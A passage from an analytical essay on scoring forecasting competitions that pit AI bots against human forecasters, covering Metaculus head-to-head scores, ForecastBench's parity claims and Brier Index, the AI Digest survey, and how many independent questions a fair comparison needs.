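In the latest published season, from January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into one and calculated a head-to-head score. For a yes/no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability), using the probabilities given to the outcome that occurred. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they averaged −20.03, with an interval from −28.63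 to −11.41. The bots have clearly improved relative to the professionals, but the latest interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the professionals are still ahead.

The width of the interval implies that the score difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the professionals' true lead is 1.25 points, about 840 independent questions would be needed for the expected lead to reach two standard errors. With 99 questions, the lead would have to be about 3.6 points to reach that threshold.

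Counting the questions each side won would have given a different result. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, a split that two equally good teams would produce less than 1% of the time. But the bots often won by larger margins. Counting wins is also a bad way to judge forecasts of jumps, because a truthful forecast loses to one that gave the jump a lower probability whenever no jump occurs.

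Two features of the set-up affect how far the result generalizes. The platform rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range, so bots are not penalized for their worst errors, while the interface prevents people from submitting such forecasts. The professionals also had up to three days to work on their forecasts and could read each other's comments, while bots had an hour and a half.

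Metaculus ranks individual bots by the sum of their peer scores, so rank depends on how many questions a bot answers as well as on its skill. One bot whose average score would have put it in the top five came 41st because it answered only 51 questions. Using the sum is still a reasonable way to keep bots from ranking highly through a lucky average. The top ten bots' averages ranged only from 13.2 to 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so their order is weak evidence of which bots forecast better.

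The log score also affects how developers build bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winners of the autumn 2025 season, capping extreme probabilities was the feature most strongly associated with a better result. A bot that forecasts 99.9% gains almost nothing over 97% when it is right, but can lose hundreds of points on the occasional question it misreads.

### ForecastBench: one threshold at a time

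Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half are generated by applying templates to published data. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year than it is today. All the questions have yes/no answers, so a forecast doesn't show how large a change the forecaster expects, and the benchmark can't identify who foresaw a jump. FRI planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

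Models join at different times and answer different questions, so the raw Brier score would favor those that got easy ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, correct for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For data questions, they estimate it from all forecasters' results, with one term for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty.

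Subtracting the market's score keeps the rule proper, but comparisons across different questions are fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market is about the same on easy and hard ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that the lead varies with difficulty. When the market's Brier score is one unit higher, the average forecaster's is only about two thirds of a unit higher, so forecasters look better relative to the market on hard questions. The superforecasters' mix of questions happened to give them little advantage or disadvantage, and correcting for it changed their score by only 0.0006.

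ForecastBench publishes the results on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% on the index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed in their post that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. They withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026, after a reader pointed out that with a single question the index reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

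The fault becomes negligible as the number of questions grows. A forecaster who believes that every event has an 80% chance does best by reporting 100% if there is one question, about 85% if there are ten independent questions and 80.3% if there are a hundred. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, but it changes the gaps between them and the trends. Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the same data in a straight line on both scales and estimated that models would match superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier scale and in May 2027 on the index.

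### What "parity" means on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests check whether the data rule out equal accuracy, so a high p-value can mean either that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate or that the data are too sparse to tell. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

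The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and later models answered different ones. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised this objection in April, when superforecasters still led clearly on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and FRI lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

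ForecastBench index values from different dates are not comparable, because the scale shifts as questions are added. To return to a familiar scale, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions before taking the square root. This average rose by 37% as new questions came in. Dominus calculated that this increase lowered the superforecasters' index on market questions from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts.

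High scores on market questions may also reflect the market's accuracy, because models in the main tournament see a market price, as the superforecasters did, and can copy it. Bastani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the prices in its prompts. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found 442 reliably worse and none reliably better, after correcting for the number of tests. The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a less accurate price from ten days earlier. It still suggests that most entries would have done better to submit the price unchanged.

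Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction for the other 525 tests, because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled out both forecasters. But FRI had singled out Cassi for ranking high on much the same data, so its result isn't fully independent evidence.

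### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey is the exercise most directly about AI capabilities. For 2025, 421 people forecast five benchmark scores, OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks, company revenue and public concern. Epoch AI judged the results mainly by comparing the median forecast with the outcome, which is not a proper score of anyone's distribution. How good the group looks depends on the scale:

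| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | Difference | Log or logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 0.55 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 1.03 |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | 0.64 |
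| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 1.16 |

The last column uses logits for the benchmarks and logarithms for the other two. The misses on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are nearly equal in logits, though one is almost twice the other in percentage points. Epoch AI's author found the revenue forecast the most striking miss, but the forecast of public concern was much further off relative to the outcome. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI changed the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

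Three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings resolved, all as yes. The median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.258. A forecast of 50% on each question would have scored 0.250. Three related questions are too few to conclude that the group had no skill.

Respondents could add 80% intervals, but most did not. The intervals contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. The 58% figure comes from 111 people forecasting a single outcome, so it doesn't show that these forecasters are overconfident in general. If revenue had been slightly lower, many more of the intervals would have contained it.

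The survey's leaderboard gives individual scores, ranging from about −6 to 2. Neither Epoch AI's analysis nor AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* states the formula, so readers can't tell from either whether the score is proper. Eli Lifland, the organiser who chose the scoring method, also decided how questions resolved, and he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

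With about ten resolved questions, the ranking of more than 400 people is mostly luck. Even if they were all equally skilled, the top scorer would be expected to finish about three standard deviations above the average. Comparing large groups does not help much, because everyone is scored on the same few outcomes. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the rest averaged 0.059, a difference Epoch AI calls statistically insignificant (p = 0.39). The 2026 survey closed to new forecasts in January but covers the whole year, so it has no final ranking yet.

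### A vote share is not a probability

A forecast between 0 and 100% is not always a probability. One question in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s expert panel, described scenarios of AI progress and asked panellists to predict how the panel would later vote on which scenario had best matched events. FRI first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but changed the wording after criticism from readers of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

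The critics compared the question to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is 99% if the standard deviation is 2 points, but 84% if it is 5 points, so the expected share alone does not determine the chance of winning. An organiser could score the predicted shares once the panel has voted, but scoring them as Brier forecasts of which scenario happened would penalise panellists for answering the question they were asked.

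### Comparing two forecasters

To compare two forecasters, an organiser should subtract one score from the other on every question that both answered, then analyse the differences. This removes the effect of question difficulty that both forecasters share. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45. If the forecasters answered separate sets of questions, the standard deviation would be 1.41, and the organiser would need ten times as many questions for the same precision.

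In a 2024 post on its method, Metaculus shows how unstable rankings are without enough questions. One bot, mf-bot-3, ranked 40th among bots but first when compared directly with the professionals. This was partly because it lost 383 points by forecasting 1% on a single question about a music award. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the direct comparison.

The standard error of the average difference is its standard deviation divided by √n, for n independent questions. Consider again the benchmark that has a 20% chance of a jump, with one forecaster who says 20% and another who says 1%. Under the log score, the truthful forecaster's advantage averages 0.43 per question, with a standard deviation of 1.28. The average reaches two standard errors when

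n = (2 × 1.28/0.43)² ≈ 36.

Under the CRPS, which is proportional to the Brier score here, the advantage averages 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.152, so n is about 71 questions. These values of n are higher than the earlier ones, which were only for being in the lead, because a lead can easily be luck. Even with this many questions, the observed difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors takes roughly twice as many questions.

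Independence is the harder requirement. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many questions the organiser adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. For the two jump forecasts, the requirements become:

| Correlation between questions | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, CRPS |
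|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 56 | About 240 |
| 0.02 | 126 | No number is enough |
| 0.03 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Benchmarks that all respond to the same new model are probably correlated at well above 0.03. If so, adding more benchmarks in the same year helps little, and the organiser needs more years, or questions that depend on different causes.

Metaculus accounts for dependence between questions by giving related ones less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a value will pass 0, 1 or 2, each question gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions then count as 1.5, and 64 count as about 6. Metaculus admits that these weights are partly a matter of judgment, and one bot fell from 18th to 36th place when they were applied. An alternative is to average the differences within each group of questions that share a cause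 and treat each average as one observation. If a single model release settled 30 benchmark questions, they would together count as one observation.

Standard tests can also fail when jumps are rare. With ten of the questions above, there is an 11% chance that no jump occurs. The forecaster who said 1% then scores better on all ten by the same margin, so the standard deviation of the differences is zero and she appears certain to be better in a t-test. Bootstrapping, a common alternative that resamples the questions, gives the same wrong answer because resampling questions without jumps can't produce a jump. Before trusting either test, the organiser should check that the record contains several of the events that the two forecasters disagreed about.

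Testing many forecasters also produces false winners. If 500 bots were exactly as good as the professionals, about 12 would appear significantly better at the usual 95% level. Metaculus therefore picks its team of bots using questions the professionals did not answer, then compares the team with the professionals once, on the questions both answered.
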